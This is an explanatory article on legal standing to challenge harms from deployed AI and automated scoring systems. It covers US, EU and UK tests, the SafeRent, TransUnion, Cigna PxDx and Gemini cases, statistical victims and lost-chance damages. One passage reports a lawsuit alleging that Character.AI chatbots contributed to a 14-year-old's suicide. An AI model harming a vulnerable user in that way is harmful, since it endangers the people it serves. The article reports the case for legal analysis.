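# Who has standing to challenge harms from deployed AI systems

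## What is standing, and who might claim it against an AI system?

Standing is a party's right to have a court hear its claim. A court that finds no standing ends the case without deciding whether the defendant broke the law. Landlords, employers, lenders and public bodies now use automated systems to score people, and when such a system causes harm, the rules of standing determine who can take the matter to court. Those rules differ between the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

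In spring 2021, Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a federally funded housing voucher, applied for an apartment. The property manager, Metropolitan Management Group, refused her because a screening company had scored her too low. Louis sent references from two landlords to show that she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years. Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result, according to the ABC News article *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*.

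The score came from SafeRent Solutions. *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, by federal judge Angel Kelley (2023), describes how it worked, taking the plaintiffs' allegations as true, as judges do at that stage. SafeRent combined credit history, bankruptcy records, overdue accounts, eviction history and other data into a number between 200 and 800. Each landlord chose a minimum score without knowing how SafeRent weighted the data, and SafeRent then answered accept, decline or accept with conditions. The calculation left out housing vouchers, although Louis's voucher covered about 69% of her rent. She ended up in an apartment that cost $200 a month more, in an area with more crime.

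Her complaint also concerned other rental applicants. In October 2021 the median credit score in the United States was 725 for white consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 612 for Black consumers, so a rental score that relies on credit history will tend to rank Black and Hispanic applicants lower. Lawyers call this disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice burdens a protected group more than others without adequate justification.

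### The possible challengers

Louis was the obvious plaintiff, but one tenant's extra rent seldom justifies the cost of a federal lawsuit. In May 2022 she and Monica Douglas, another Black voucher holder, brought a class action, in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, they proposed two classes. One included all voucher holders who had failed to get housing in Massachusetts because of a SafeRent score, and the other included only the Black and Hispanic applicants among them.

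A local charity that helps people on low incomes find homes joined the two women's lawsuit. It sued over its own loss, the extra staff time it spent finding somewhere else for each client with a low score. Kelley let that claim proceed in July 2023, a year before the Supreme Court narrowed the ground on which US organisations can make such claims. The charity, the Community Action Agency of Somerville (2024), remained a party in its own right to the end and notified the court that it had settled its individual claims, conditional on the court's final approval of the class settlement. If Louis had been looking for a job instead of a home, a trade union might have played a similar role on behalf of its members.

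The federal government took part without suing anyone, by filing a statement of interest, a brief in which the United States gives its view of the law in a dispute between other parties. Its main point, according to the summary in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)* (2023), was that the federal ban on housing discrimination extends to screening companies. Regulators and government departments can also bring cases themselves where a statute gives them the power, without having to show that the score harmed them.

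Auditors gained a role only through the settlement, which the court approved in November 2024. Under it, SafeRent may not use its score to issue an "approve" or "decline" recommendation for a voucher holder unless civil rights experts have validated the scoring model for fairness. A researcher who had tested the score in 2021 and found the same disparity would have had valuable evidence but no obvious injury to sue over.

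### Standing, cause of action, complaint and remedy

A party needs a cause of action as well as standing. A cause of action is the legal rule that gives someone a claim to a remedy, and Louis's came from the Fair Housing Act, the federal statute against housing discrimination, and from Massachusetts law. SafeRent argued that the charity lacked standing and that the Act did not apply to a company that makes no housing decisions. Kelley rejected both arguments. Although the charity had standing, Kelley dismissed the claims under the state's consumer protection statute because SafeRent's conduct did not count as "trade or commerce" under that statute.

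A person can also have a cause of action but lack standing. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a dispute over credit reports, the U.S. Supreme Court imagined a factory that pollutes land in Maine in breach of a federal environmental law. Suppose Congress has given everyone a cause of action over such breaches, and both the landowner and a resident of Hawaii sue. Only the landowner may proceed, because the pollution did not harm the Hawaii resident, and Congress cannot change that result by passing a broader statute.

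Someone who complains to a regulator asks a public authority to look into a possible breach of the law, and does not have to meet a court's rules on standing, as they would in a lawsuit. An American tenant can complain of discrimination to the Department of Housing and Urban Development, and anyone in the EU who thinks a company has misused their personal data can complain to a data protection authority. Complaining costs little, but the authority, not the complainant, decides how far to investigate and what, if anything, to demand of the company.

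Standing also depends on the remedy. US federal courts require a plaintiff to show standing separately for damages, which are money for a loss, and for an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. In *TransUnion*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. She was at risk, but she has no loss for which a court could award damages. A risk of future harm can be enough for an injunction if it is substantial and imminent, but a past harm that will not recur is not enough.

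A rejected tenant who has already found another home and has no plans to move may be able to claim the extra rent but not an order that changes the score. Someone about to apply for an apartment may be able to seek the order but has no loss to claim yet. Kelley allowed Louis to pursue both kinds of relief at the opening stage, and the settlement made a further ruling unnecessary. A settlement can also include changes that a judge might not have ordered. SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.175 million for class members, and to change its practices for at least five years, without admitting fault.

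### The baseline tests

To have standing in a US federal court, a plaintiff must show injury in fact (a concrete and personal harm that has happened or is about to happen), traceability (the defendant's conduct likely caused the harm) and redressability (a court order would likely repair or prevent it). The requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which confines federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". *Article III Standing*, by the campaign group EPIC, traces the doctrine to two cases of the 1920s and its modern wording to *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). State courts follow their own rules.

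A small injury can be enough, as Louis's $200 a month was. The injury also doesn't always have to be a measurable loss, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in January 2026 in *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections*. A congressman had challenged his state's practice of counting postal ballots that arrive after election day. The Court held that a candidate has a personal stake in how officials count the votes in his own election, whether or not the rule hurts his chances. But it based this on the special position of candidates, which it distinguished from that of ordinary competitors in a market, so a job applicant who objects to an unfair ranking cannot simply rely on the same argument.

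EU law has no single test for standing, because national courts hear most claims against companies and apply their own procedure. EU legislation provides two main routes. A person can sue over an infringement of their own rights, such as those the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives to data subjects, the identified or identifiable people to whom the data relate. A body can also sue if the law has designated it to do so. The main example is a qualified entity, an organisation that a member state has chosen to bring representative actions for consumers, which need not have suffered any harm itself. Article 80 of the GDPR also provides a route for non-profit bodies in data protection cases.

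In the United Kingdom, the test depends on the type of claim. Someone suing a private company needs a personal cause of action, such as a breach of their own contract or discrimination against them, and the courts seldom treat standing as a separate question. Judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, is open to more claimants. In England and Wales, section 31(3) of the *Senior Courts Act 1981* requires only "a sufficient interest in the matter to which the application relates".

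Judges can read that phrase broadly or narrowly. *Standing* (Oxford University Press) recounts the leading case, in which a federation of small businesses objected that the tax authority had overlooked some of the tax that casual newspaper workers owed. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Denning thought the federation's interest was sufficient, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, disagreed. Claims under the Human Rights Act 1998 face a stricter test. The claimant must be a "victim", which broadly means someone whom the public body's act directly affects. A charity may therefore have a sufficient interest in a government algorithm but be unable to argue that the algorithm breaches human rights unless it finds a victim to bring the claim.

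### Provider and deployer

Two companies were involved in Louis's failed application for the apartment. SafeRent was the provider, the party that develops or supplies a system, and Metropolitan was the deployer, the party that uses it on or for others. SafeRent argued that it only supplied a score and left the decision to landlords, but Metropolitan had told Louis that it could not override the score.

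This matters for standing because an injury must be traceable to the chosen defendant, and someone else's free choice in between weakens that link. It also matters for the cause of action. Ruling only on the allegations, Kelley held that the Fair Housing Act covers conduct that makes housing unavailable, whoever engages in it, and that the plaintiffs had plausibly described SafeRent as the party in effective control. Six days earlier, a federal court in Connecticut had decided a case against the same company, under its former name, over a different screening product. After a full trial, the plaintiffs in that case had failed to prove that the company made housing unavailable to anyone.

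Who can sue may also differ between the deployer and the provider. Louis, Douglas and the charity all sued SafeRent, but only Louis sued Metropolitan, because it had refused only her. Douglas had applied to a different landlord, who was not a defendant and accepted her on appeal. A change at the provider can also reach applicants to every landlord that buys the score, while an injunction against one deployer changes only how that landlord picks its tenants.

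### Why courts restrict standing

Courts give several reasons for hearing only some of the people who object to a practice. One is that judges see the consequences of a ruling more clearly when the person suing has suffered an actual loss. Another, which carries the most weight in the United States, is that judicial power is limited. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors tried and failed to restrict an abortion drug that they neither prescribed nor used. The U.S. Supreme Court held that general objections to policy belong with elected politicians, even if that means nobody can sue. It added that the rule protects the people most directly affected, who may prefer not to sue or to argue the case differently. Limiting who can sue also protects defendants. The Court reasoned in *TransUnion* that without such limits, Congress could let almost anyone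 sue almost any company over almost any breach of federal law, and that private plaintiffs are not accountable to voters for the cases they choose. EPIC replies that a suit between two private parties does not threaten the elected branches, especially when Congress has authorised it.

All of these reasons assume that the defendant has harmed a recognisable person. Automated scoring strains that assumption. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) point out in *A relationship and not a thing* that a machine-learning model learns patterns from a population and then applies them to individuals, so the harm originates in data about a group, while the law offers remedies to one person at a time. Their example is facial recognition. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested Robert Williams, who sued in 2021 for compensation and for changes to how the city's police use the technology. He could ask for those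 changes because he had been jailed. Someone who only faced a higher risk of arrest because of the same software would have found it much harder to get into court.

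## How can harm to a group be certain when no member can prove a loss?

Suppose an employer uses a scoring system to fill places on a training scheme. The employer receives 1,000 applications from each of two equally qualified groups, A and B. The system selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B. If an unbiased system would have selected half of each group, group B has lost 200 places.

The system rejected 700 members of group B, and an unbiased system would still have rejected 500 of them. The numbers don't show which 200 lost a place through the bias, so each of the 700 has a 200 in 700 chance, about 28.6%, of being one of them. In most civil cases, a claimant must prove that the defendant's wrong more likely than not caused the loss, which means a probability above 50%. If all 700 sued separately with no other evidence, they would all lose, even though the employer certainly deprived the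 group of 200 places.

Lawyers and researchers face this problem whenever a harm is statistical, meaning that it appears in a group's rates or averages but nobody can reliably attribute it to particular members.

### The formula and its limits

Let p be the selection rate without bias and s the actual rate. The chance that bias cost a rejected person a place is:

(p − s) / (1 − s)

The top line is the share of the group that lost a place, and the bottom line is the share that the system rejected. In the example, this gives 0.2 / 0.7, or 28.6%. Other rates give these results for a group of 1,000:

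| Rate without bias (p) | Actual rate (s) | Places lost | People rejected | Chance for each rejected person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 200 | 700 | 28.6% |
| 50% | 10% | 400 | 900 | 44.4% |
| 50% | 0% | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 80% | 55% | 250 | 450 | 55.6% |

The result rises as the bias gets worse, but it never exceeds p, which it reaches when the system selects nobody from the group. If p is 50% or less, a rejected person can never get above one half on these figures alone, however severe the bias. For a job that takes one applicant in 50, the ceiling is 2%. Proof is easier where most people succeed. If an unbiased system would select 80% of the group, the result passes one half once the actual selection rate drops below 60%.

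Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate the probability that an exposure caused a particular patient's disease. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, write it as 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, the rate of the bad outcome among exposed people divided by the rate among everyone else. Here the bad outcome is rejection, so the relative risk is 70/50 = 1.4 in the opening example and 45/20 = 2.25 in the last row of the table. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2, where the formula passes 50%.

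The calculation assumes that the groups are equally qualified. According to *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024), a bare disparity carries little legal weight until someone has accounted for legitimate differences between the groups. The result also depends on p. If the employer had exactly 800 places to fill, an unbiased system would have selected 400 people from each group, not 500. Group B would then have lost 100 places, and the chance that any given rejected member lost one would fall to 14.3%.

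A less obvious assumption is that the bias never helps any member of the disadvantaged group. Statisticians call this monotonicity, and a scoring system can easily violate it. A Black applicant with an excellent credit record might do better under SafeRent's score than under a landlord's own judgement. If the bias helped some members of group B, more than 200 people lost a place, while others gained one. At the extreme, an unbiased system would have rejected all 300 people selected from group B and selected 500 of the 700 who were rejected. The chance that an unbiased system would have selected any given rejected person is then 500 in 700, or about 71.4%.

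Without monotonicity, 28.6% is therefore only a lower bound, and the upper bound is 71.4%. Tian and Pearl prove that the data cannot narrow this range without further assumptions. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean ruling about smoking and lung cancer, points out that a relative risk below 2 does not show that causation is unlikely in a given case. But the claimant normally has the burden of proof, and a range from well below one half to well above it does not meet that burden.

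Harms that vary in amount, such as a higher rent or a lower wage, are even harder to assess. According to *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026), assuming monotonicity is no longer enough to give a single probability of causation for these harms, and often leaves a wide range.

Unlike a panel of interviewers, an automated system can be rerun on the same applications. An expert with the model and the stored applications could remove the source of the bias, run every application again and see whose result changes, which might identify the 200 people. But the defendant usually holds both the model and the data, and the two sides would have to agree on what the unbiased version of the model looks like.

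### Where the problem arises in a lawsuit

A rejected applicant can often get past the first stage of a case because the rejection itself is something to complain of. In some US discrimination cases, it is enough that the applicant could not compete on an equal footing, whether or not they would have won the place. The later stages are harder, because the claimant has to prove causation and the court has to put a figure on one person's loss.

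Judge Frank Easterbrook gave a similar example in *Baylie v. Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago* (2007), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit federal appeals court. Suppose that 1,000 equally qualified employees, 150 of them Black, apply for 100 promotions. An employer that ignored race would promote about 15 Black employees, but this one promotes 10. Even if statistics rule out chance as the explanation, they do not show which of the 140 Black employees who were not promoted would have received the other five promotions. Each had a probability of 5 in 140, or about 3.6%, of being one of those five.

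In the actual case, the two employees' expert found that Black workers at the bank were promoted less often than comparable white workers, a difference of one promotion every 20 years. Because the employees applied for about three promotions a year, the court put the chance that race had decided any one application at 1 in 60. The finding also disappeared when the analysis covered only full-time staff like them. The court ruled against them for lack of evidence and did not mention standing.

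Easterbrook still accepted that statistics could make the difference for someone whose other evidence had already brought the case close to 50%. He also thought them more useful when a group asks a judge to change how an employer promotes people. Such an order does not depend on knowing who lost out in the past.

US employment law also gives some help to claimants who have proved discrimination. The employer must then prove that the discrimination made no difference to the individual claimant, as Judge Richard Posner explained in the Seventh Circuit's *Doll v. Brown* (1996). In the opening example, the employer could reply that an unbiased system would have rejected five in seven claimants anyway. Some courts demand "clear and convincing" proof, a higher standard that this reply may not meet. If the employer failed to meet it for any of the 700 claimants, it would have to pay for 700 places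 even though its discrimination took only 200.

### Compensating people for a lost chance

Posner proposed treating the lost chance itself as the injury. Charles Doll was an electrician at a veterans' hospital, which refused to consider him for promotion to foreman after he had surgery for throat cancer. The job went to the second in command, who had beaten Doll to that position two years earlier. The trial judge awarded Doll $61,508 in back pay, as if he would certainly have become foreman. The appeals court overturned the award and suggested that if Doll had had a 20% chance of the job, he might receive 20% of the back pay.

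Courts had developed this approach in medical negligence cases. If a doctor fails to diagnose a cancer and the patient loses a 25% chance of survival, the court awards 25% of the damages for the death. Posner thought the approach especially suitable for competitive promotions, because several people can lose a chance at the same job even though only one of them could have got it.

In the opening example, suppose that a place is worth $10,000. Each of the 700 rejected people would receive about $2,857, and the employer would pay $2 million, the value of the 200 lost places. Under the ordinary rule it would pay nothing. Where the rates are 80% and 55%, the employer may pay too much under the ordinary rule. Each of the 450 rejected people can show a 55.6% chance and claim the full value of a place, so the employer may have to pay for 450 places when the group lost only 250. Posner accepted that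 courts would have to reduce awards in strong cases as well as allow them in weak ones, or defendants would pay too much overall. Claimants who can now recover in full would therefore receive less.

The main objection is that the percentages can be little more than guesses. Posner could not say whether Doll's chance had been 5%, 10% or 40%, and because neither side had argued the point, the Seventh Circuit only recommended the approach. It was more confident in *Biondo v. City of Chicago* (2004), where it called the loss of a chance "the best way to handle probabilistic injuries". Yet the verdicts in that case show how badly the method can go wrong. The jury gave one man a 0% chance of becoming a captain, although he had since become one. It found another man 90% likely to become a captain but certain to reach the next rank, which is open only to captains. An automated system that makes thousands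 of similar decisions should give a jury better data than one foreman's vacancy does, but only if the claimant can obtain the records.

### Dividing the group's loss

Courts can also start from the group's total loss and divide it equally (pro rata) among the members. In the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. City of Miami* (1999), the city had made two police promotions on the basis of race, passing over 23 eligible officers for one post and 12 for the other. Because the police chief had chosen through subjective interviews, nobody could tell which two of the 35 would otherwise have been promoted. The trial judge gave each of them the full benefit of a promotion, about $9 million in total, although the two promotions together were worth little more than $500,000. The appeals court called this a windfall and ordered that each officer instead receive one twenty-third of the value of the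 first promotion or one twelfth of the value of the second.

Pro rata relief gives the same result as compensation for a lost chance if every affected person claims, but a different one if some do not. Suppose only 350 of the 700 rejected applicants claim. Paying each of them for a 28.6% chance would cost the employer the value of 100 places. Dividing the whole loss among them would cost the employer the value of 200 places and double each claimant's share to 57.1% of a place.

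In *United States v. City of New York* (2012), Judge Nicholas Garaufis of the Eastern District of New York had to decide how to divide a group's loss among its members. Two unlawful fire department exams had deprived Black and Hispanic candidates of an estimated 293 jobs, worth about $125 million in wages before deducting what the candidates had earned elsewhere. The city wanted to divide the loss by the number of people who might have been eligible, and presumably to keep the unclaimed shares. Garaufis divided it among the eligible people who filed claims. He reasoned that any windfall to them came from candidates who had not claimed, and that the city would still pay no more than the harm it had done.

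Equal shares give money to some people who lost nothing, and they can also prevent a defendant from contesting individual claims. The Supreme Court objected to the second effect in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), a proposed class action over pay and promotion. It rejected what it called "Trial by Formula" and held that Wal-Mart was entitled to a separate decision on each employee's eligibility for back pay. Garaufis adopted his scheme a year later, but the court had already found the city liable, and an individual process checked each claimant's eligibility and other earnings. A group that hopes to avoid individual hearings entirely by using a formula has a much weaker position.

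### Statistical victims and the other obstacles

Metcalf and colleagues brought the question of standing into AI research. They describe how, as industry spread harms across large populations, US courts began to deal with the "statistical victim", a member of a class whose injury is a matter of probability, as well as the individual victim. The modern class action rule of the 1960s gave courts a procedure for doing so. But in their view, how to add up probabilistic harms is still an open question, and US courts continue to dismiss many claims about algorithms for lack of an injury in fact.

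The back pay cases answer that question only for a known pool of applicants and a proven breach of the law. Some of the cases that Metcalf and colleagues discuss also failed for reasons other than standing in the strict sense. In one, Black video creators accused YouTube of restricting their videos because of race. The court dismissed the discrimination claim because the creators had not shown that the company intended to discriminate, which is a requirement of the cause of action, not of standing. Lack of information was still a problem for the creators. They relied on a Google researcher's criticism of biased filtering tools, and the court replied that it could not know whether YouTube used the same tools.

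The 700 applicants in the example at least know that they applied and failed, but many people never learn that an automated system made a decision about them. An employer's software may remove a candidate before any human reads the application, and the candidate hears nothing. Metcalf and colleagues describe how German journalists tested software that scored job candidates on video and found that adding a bookcase to the background changed a candidate's personality scores. A real candidate would have had no reason to suspect this and would have needed the model, its data and an expert to prove it. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, calls this the knowledge gap problem.

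Sometimes the loss has not happened yet. Someone whose data a company has leaked faces a higher risk of identity theft, but thieves may never use the data. Unlike in the hiring example, where 200 people did lose a place, it is possible that nobody has lost anything so far. The obstacle is then standing itself, as with the near miss on the road in *TransUnion*. A claimant who wants damages may have to wait until the harm occurs, and by then it can be difficult to trace to one leak among several.

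A loss can also be certain but too small to pursue. If a pricing system overcharges a million customers by $2 each, the company gains $2 million. Each customer can prove the loss with a receipt, but suing would cost more than $2. Smuha calls this the threshold problem. Because the problem is mainly cost, a procedure that combines the claims can solve it without changing what counts as harm.

Other people belong to an inferred group, which exists only as a model's prediction. A lender's model might find that people who fill in forms late at night and own a certain type of phone repay less often, and the lender might then charge them more. These people do not know each other and usually do not know that the group exists. Sandra Wachter argues in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) that anti-discrimination law in North America and Europe does not protect such groups unless they correspond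 to a protected one, such as a race or sex. A discrimination claim would then fail for lack of a cause of action, even with perfect statistical evidence.

### Harm to society

Finally, the harm may fall on society as a whole. Smuha gives the example of a facial recognition system that works badly for people of colour. Each person it wrongly identifies suffers an individual harm, and these harms together are a collective harm. Everyone, including people the system never scans, also has an interest in living in a society that does not discriminate by skin colour, and damage to that interest is a societal harm. The 200 lost places are a collective harm because particular people lost them, even though nobody can name those people. A societal harm would remain even if a court could identify and compensate them all.

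Individual lawsuits are poorly suited to such harm. It often builds up over years through the actions of many organisations, so there may be no single defendant whose conduct caused it. People may also consent to a practice because they gain from it, even though it also affects people who did not consent. Smuha gives the example of voters' data, which companies can use to influence an election, which affects everybody.

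Smuha, like Metcalf and colleagues, looks to environmental law for a solution. Under EU environmental law, members of the public can obtain information, comment on proposed projects and challenge certain public decisions without showing that they have suffered harm. Smuha proposes similar rights for AI, including a right for anyone to challenge a public body that adopts a system without a proper impact assessment. Metcalf and colleagues want developers in the United States to submit impact assessments to a public agency, which people could sue if it accepted an inadequate one. The US environmental law they draw on is narrower than the EU's, because a person who sues over an environmental assessment must still show that the agency's decision adversely affects them. A similar rule for AI would help people who live with a system's effects more than those who object to it on society's behalf.

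Both proposals face a measurement problem. An inspector can measure the pollution in a river but has no equivalent test for damage to equality or the rule of law. Smuha acknowledges this and suggests breaking such values down into parts that an agency could monitor, as existing rule of law indexes do. Heidi Lund, an adviser at Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues in the board's analysis *Collective Societal Risks* that the gap in EU law has not closed since then. In her view, EU rules concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and harm to individuals, and miss the cumulative effects of AI systems that are each lawful on their own.

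## When can an affected person or a class sue in a US federal court?

A federal plaintiff has to show an injury, trace it to the defendant and ask for a remedy that would redress it. If one of the 700 people whom the employer turned down for the training scheme sued, her injury might be the lost place or, on a broader view, having to compete under a biased score. To trace the injury to the scoring system, she has to show that the employer ran the system on her application and that the result could have affected the decision. Money would compensate her for the loss, and an order to change the system would help her if she plans to apply again.

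A plaintiff needs more proof of standing as the case goes on. At first, a judge usually asks only whether her allegations are plausible. If the defendant produces evidence against them, she has to answer with her own, and at trial she has to prove standing like any other disputed fact. A plaintiff who can only guess how an AI system treated her may therefore get through the first stage and fail at the next.

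### False information that nobody has seen

Spokeo's website searches databases to compile profiles of people. Its profile of Thomas Robins described him as a married father in his fifties with a job, a graduate degree and a comfortable income. Robins said all of this was wrong and sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that requires companies selling reports about people to take reasonable steps to make the reports accurate. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a breach of the Act did not by itself give him standing. He also needed a "concrete" harm, meaning one that actually exists, though it need not be physical or financial. A wrong postcode, for instance, probably wouldn't harm anyone. The Court sent the case back, and in 2017 an appeals court decided that errors like those in Robins's profile could hurt someone looking for work.

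*TransUnion* made the rule stricter. TransUnion, the company, sold lenders an alert for customers whose names matched one on a government list of suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Its software compared only first and last names. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing such an alert, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people with false alerts in their files. A jury awarded the class more than $60 million.

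In 2021, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only 1,853 members of a class suing TransUnion had standing to claim damages over their inaccurate files. TransUnion had sent reports on those members to potential creditors, but had kept the alerts on the other 6,332, about 77% of the class, in its own database. These figures come from the law firm Jenner & Block's summary of the ruling, *Supreme Court Limits Article III Standing for Class Action Plaintiffs*.

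The majority asked whether the harm closely resembled one that American courts had traditionally recognised. A false alert that reaches a lender resembles defamation, but defamation requires someone other than the victim to see the statement. The Court compared an unsent alert to an insulting letter left in the writer's desk drawer. It also rejected the argument that the 6,332 people whose alerts had not been sent faced a risk of future harm. They had not shown that TransUnion was likely to release the alerts, and risk alone could not support a claim for damages. Distress about the risk might have counted as a separate harm, but there was no evidence that these people knew about the alerts.

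The same reasoning applies to a wrong score that no one has used. Suppose a screening company scores every adult in a city in advance, and an audit proves that it scored one group too low. A member of that group cannot claim damages in federal court if no landlord has requested her score, even if a statute gives her a cause of action. Once a landlord receives the score, she has standing for the same reason as the 1,853 class members. If she then loses an apartment because of the score, she has an ordinary injury, as Mary Louis did, and does not need the comparison with defamation.

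A company can also use a score without sending it to anyone else. Ramirez's lawyers argued that TransUnion had disclosed the alerts to its own staff and to the firms that printed its letters. The Court said they had raised this argument too late and that it would have failed anyway. A company that passes a score from one of its programs to another has therefore probably not published it in the legal sense. But if the second program raises the customer's price, the higher price is an injury.

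EPIC objects that courts now dismiss privacy cases even when a company has clearly broken the law. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, would have allowed anyone to sue over a violation of their own private rights. Under that test, all 8,185 people could have sued, because the Act required TransUnion to take care over each person's file. Someone who complained only about errors in other people's files still could not have sued.

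### What a system could do and what it did

In *Thele v. Google* (2026), two people sued Google for switching on its Gemini AI system by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. They argued that Gemini could have gathered financial, medical and employment details from their messages without their consent. Judge Noel Wise of the federal court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case on 7 July 2026 for lack of an injury in fact. According to Vivian Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends companies in class actions, the plaintiffs had not identified any personal data that Gemini had actually accessed or used.

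Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) quotes Wise as writing that the plaintiffs had not noticed Gemini using their data "via targeted advertisements, personalized suggestions, or other changes in their services". She thus indicated that noticing such changes might have helped their case. This favours people who can see a system's effects. If software reads someone's mail and leaves no visible sign, the user has little to put in a complaint, while the company may hold a full record. Wise gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend their case.

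Proof of access might not have been enough either. In April 2026 another judge in the same district dismissed a case in which the plaintiffs alleged that tracking software on a news website had collected their IP addresses, locations and browser types. According to Inside Class Actions' *Another Court Dismisses Website Privacy Suit for Lack of Article III Standing* (2026), the judge found no concrete injury. A user who could show that Gemini had analysed a particular message would have a stronger case than these plaintiffs, because private emails are far more sensitive than a browser type.

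Wise also refused to let the *Thele* plaintiffs seek an injunction, because they could remove any future risk by turning Gemini off. That reason doesn't apply to most people scored by automated systems. A tenant can't turn off a landlord's screening software, and an applicant who refuses an employer's test usually gives up the chance at the job.

### Whether the algorithm was involved

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* depended on traceability. Six patients sued the health insurer Cigna over PxDx, a system that compares treatments with preset criteria and lets Cigna's doctors refuse payment in batches. The patients alleged that the doctors used it to refuse more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

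All six patients said that PxDx had handled their claims. Cigna disputed this for three of them, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, Christina Thornhill and Amanda Bredlow. It submitted a sworn statement by Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers, that Cigna sends a separate letter whenever it refuses a claim through PxDx and had no such letter on file for these three. The patients replied that Cigna often concealed its use of the system, but they had no evidence of this. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) therefore accepted that PxDx had not reviewed the three patients' claims.

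The three patients still had an injury because Cigna had refused to pay for their treatment, and the court accepted that these refusals to pay gave all six plaintiffs standing to claim the benefits. But plaintiffs need standing for each claim, and their other two claims, for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, were about the use of PxDx. The three could not bring those claims because Cigna had not used PxDx in refusing to pay for their treatment, so their injury was not traceable to it.

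The other three plaintiffs could continue with their claims about PxDx. Randall Rentsch had a letter showing that PxDx had reviewed his insurance claim. Samantha Dababneh and Abdulhussein Abbas had only their allegations, which Cigna did not challenge at this stage. The only claim that all six had standing to bring was for unpaid benefits, and the court dismissed it for reasons other than standing.

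This rule is hard to satisfy for people who cannot examine the system. Kessel's statement settled the point because the other side had no records to contradict it. Even Rentsch, who had the letter, learned what PxDx was only from a ProPublica news article. Cigna had refused his claim in February 2018, more than five years before the lawsuit began, and it argued that he had sued too late. A law requiring companies to tell people when an automated system contributed to a decision would help future plaintiffs show traceability without changing the test for standing.

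### Physical harm from chatbots

Standing is rarely the obstacle when a plaintiff blames an AI system for a death. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to Character.AI chatbots. She sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the chatbots, in a federal court in Florida. A death is plainly a concrete injury, and the companies mainly argued other issues.

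Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech. The two sides also disagreed about whether product liability law applied to an app and whether Google shared responsibility. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed, including product liability claims over the app's design. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech. The only notable standing question was whether Character Technologies, as the defendant, could rely on its users' right to receive speech as well as on its own rights, and Conway held that it could. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle.

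A parent in such a case would still have to prove at trial that the chatbot caused the death. That is normally harder than showing traceability, which at the start of a case requires only a plausible link between the defendant's conduct and the death, even if that conduct was not the sole or immediate cause.

### Losing the chance to compete equally

Many people have lost a competition that may have been unfair, which is a less clear injury than a death but a clearer one than an unused score. The Supreme Court considered this kind of injury in *Northeastern Florida Chapter of the Associated General Contractors v. City of Jacksonville* (1993). Jacksonville reserved 10% of its spending on city contracts for businesses owned by women and members of minority groups. An association of building contractors, most of whose members did not qualify, challenged this. An appeals court had ruled that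 the association lacked standing because it had not shown that any member would have won a reserved contract.

The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the injury was the barrier itself, which kept the contractors from competing on an equal footing. They had to show only that they were able and ready to bid and that the policy stopped them from doing so on equal terms. Under the same approach, a court hearing a challenge to the training scheme would not need to decide who lost the 200 places. All 1,000 members of group B competed under the biased score, including the 300 it selected, and any of them who meant to apply again could challenge it.

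This approach works only if the plaintiff really intends to compete. In *Carney v. Adams* (2020), a lawyer challenged a Delaware rule that reserved seats on some of the state's courts for members of the two main political parties. He belonged to neither party, but he lacked standing because he had not shown that he was ready to apply for a judgeship. The plaintiff must also have been in the competition or kept out of it, which is hard to prove when software decides who hears about an opportunity. Federal appeals courts reached different results in *Vargas v. Facebook* and *Opiotennione v. Bozzuto*, where people sued over housing advertisements they had never seen.

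Being denied equal footing is also a better basis for an injunction than for damages. François Lesage sued for damages after the University of Texas rejected him from a doctoral programme that considered race in admissions. The university showed that it would have rejected him under a race-neutral process too. In *Texas v. Lesage* (1999), the Supreme Court held that this would defeat his claim for damages, but that someone seeking to change an admissions process needs to show only that it prevents them from competing equally. An employer sued for damages over an AI system could try the same defence by rerunning the application through a corrected model.

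### Class actions and members without an injury

The same rules apply to the people who bring a class action. A named plaintiff must have a personal injury from the practice in question and cannot rely on injuries to other members of the class. Kisting-Leung, for whom the lawsuit against Cigna is named, could not challenge PxDx on behalf of patients whose claims it reviewed because it had not reviewed hers.

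Before the case can proceed as a class action, a judge must certify the class under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The members must have important questions in common, the named plaintiffs' claims must be typical of theirs, and the lawyers must be able to represent them properly. If the class seeks damages, the common questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and everyone who fits the class definition is a member unless they opt out.

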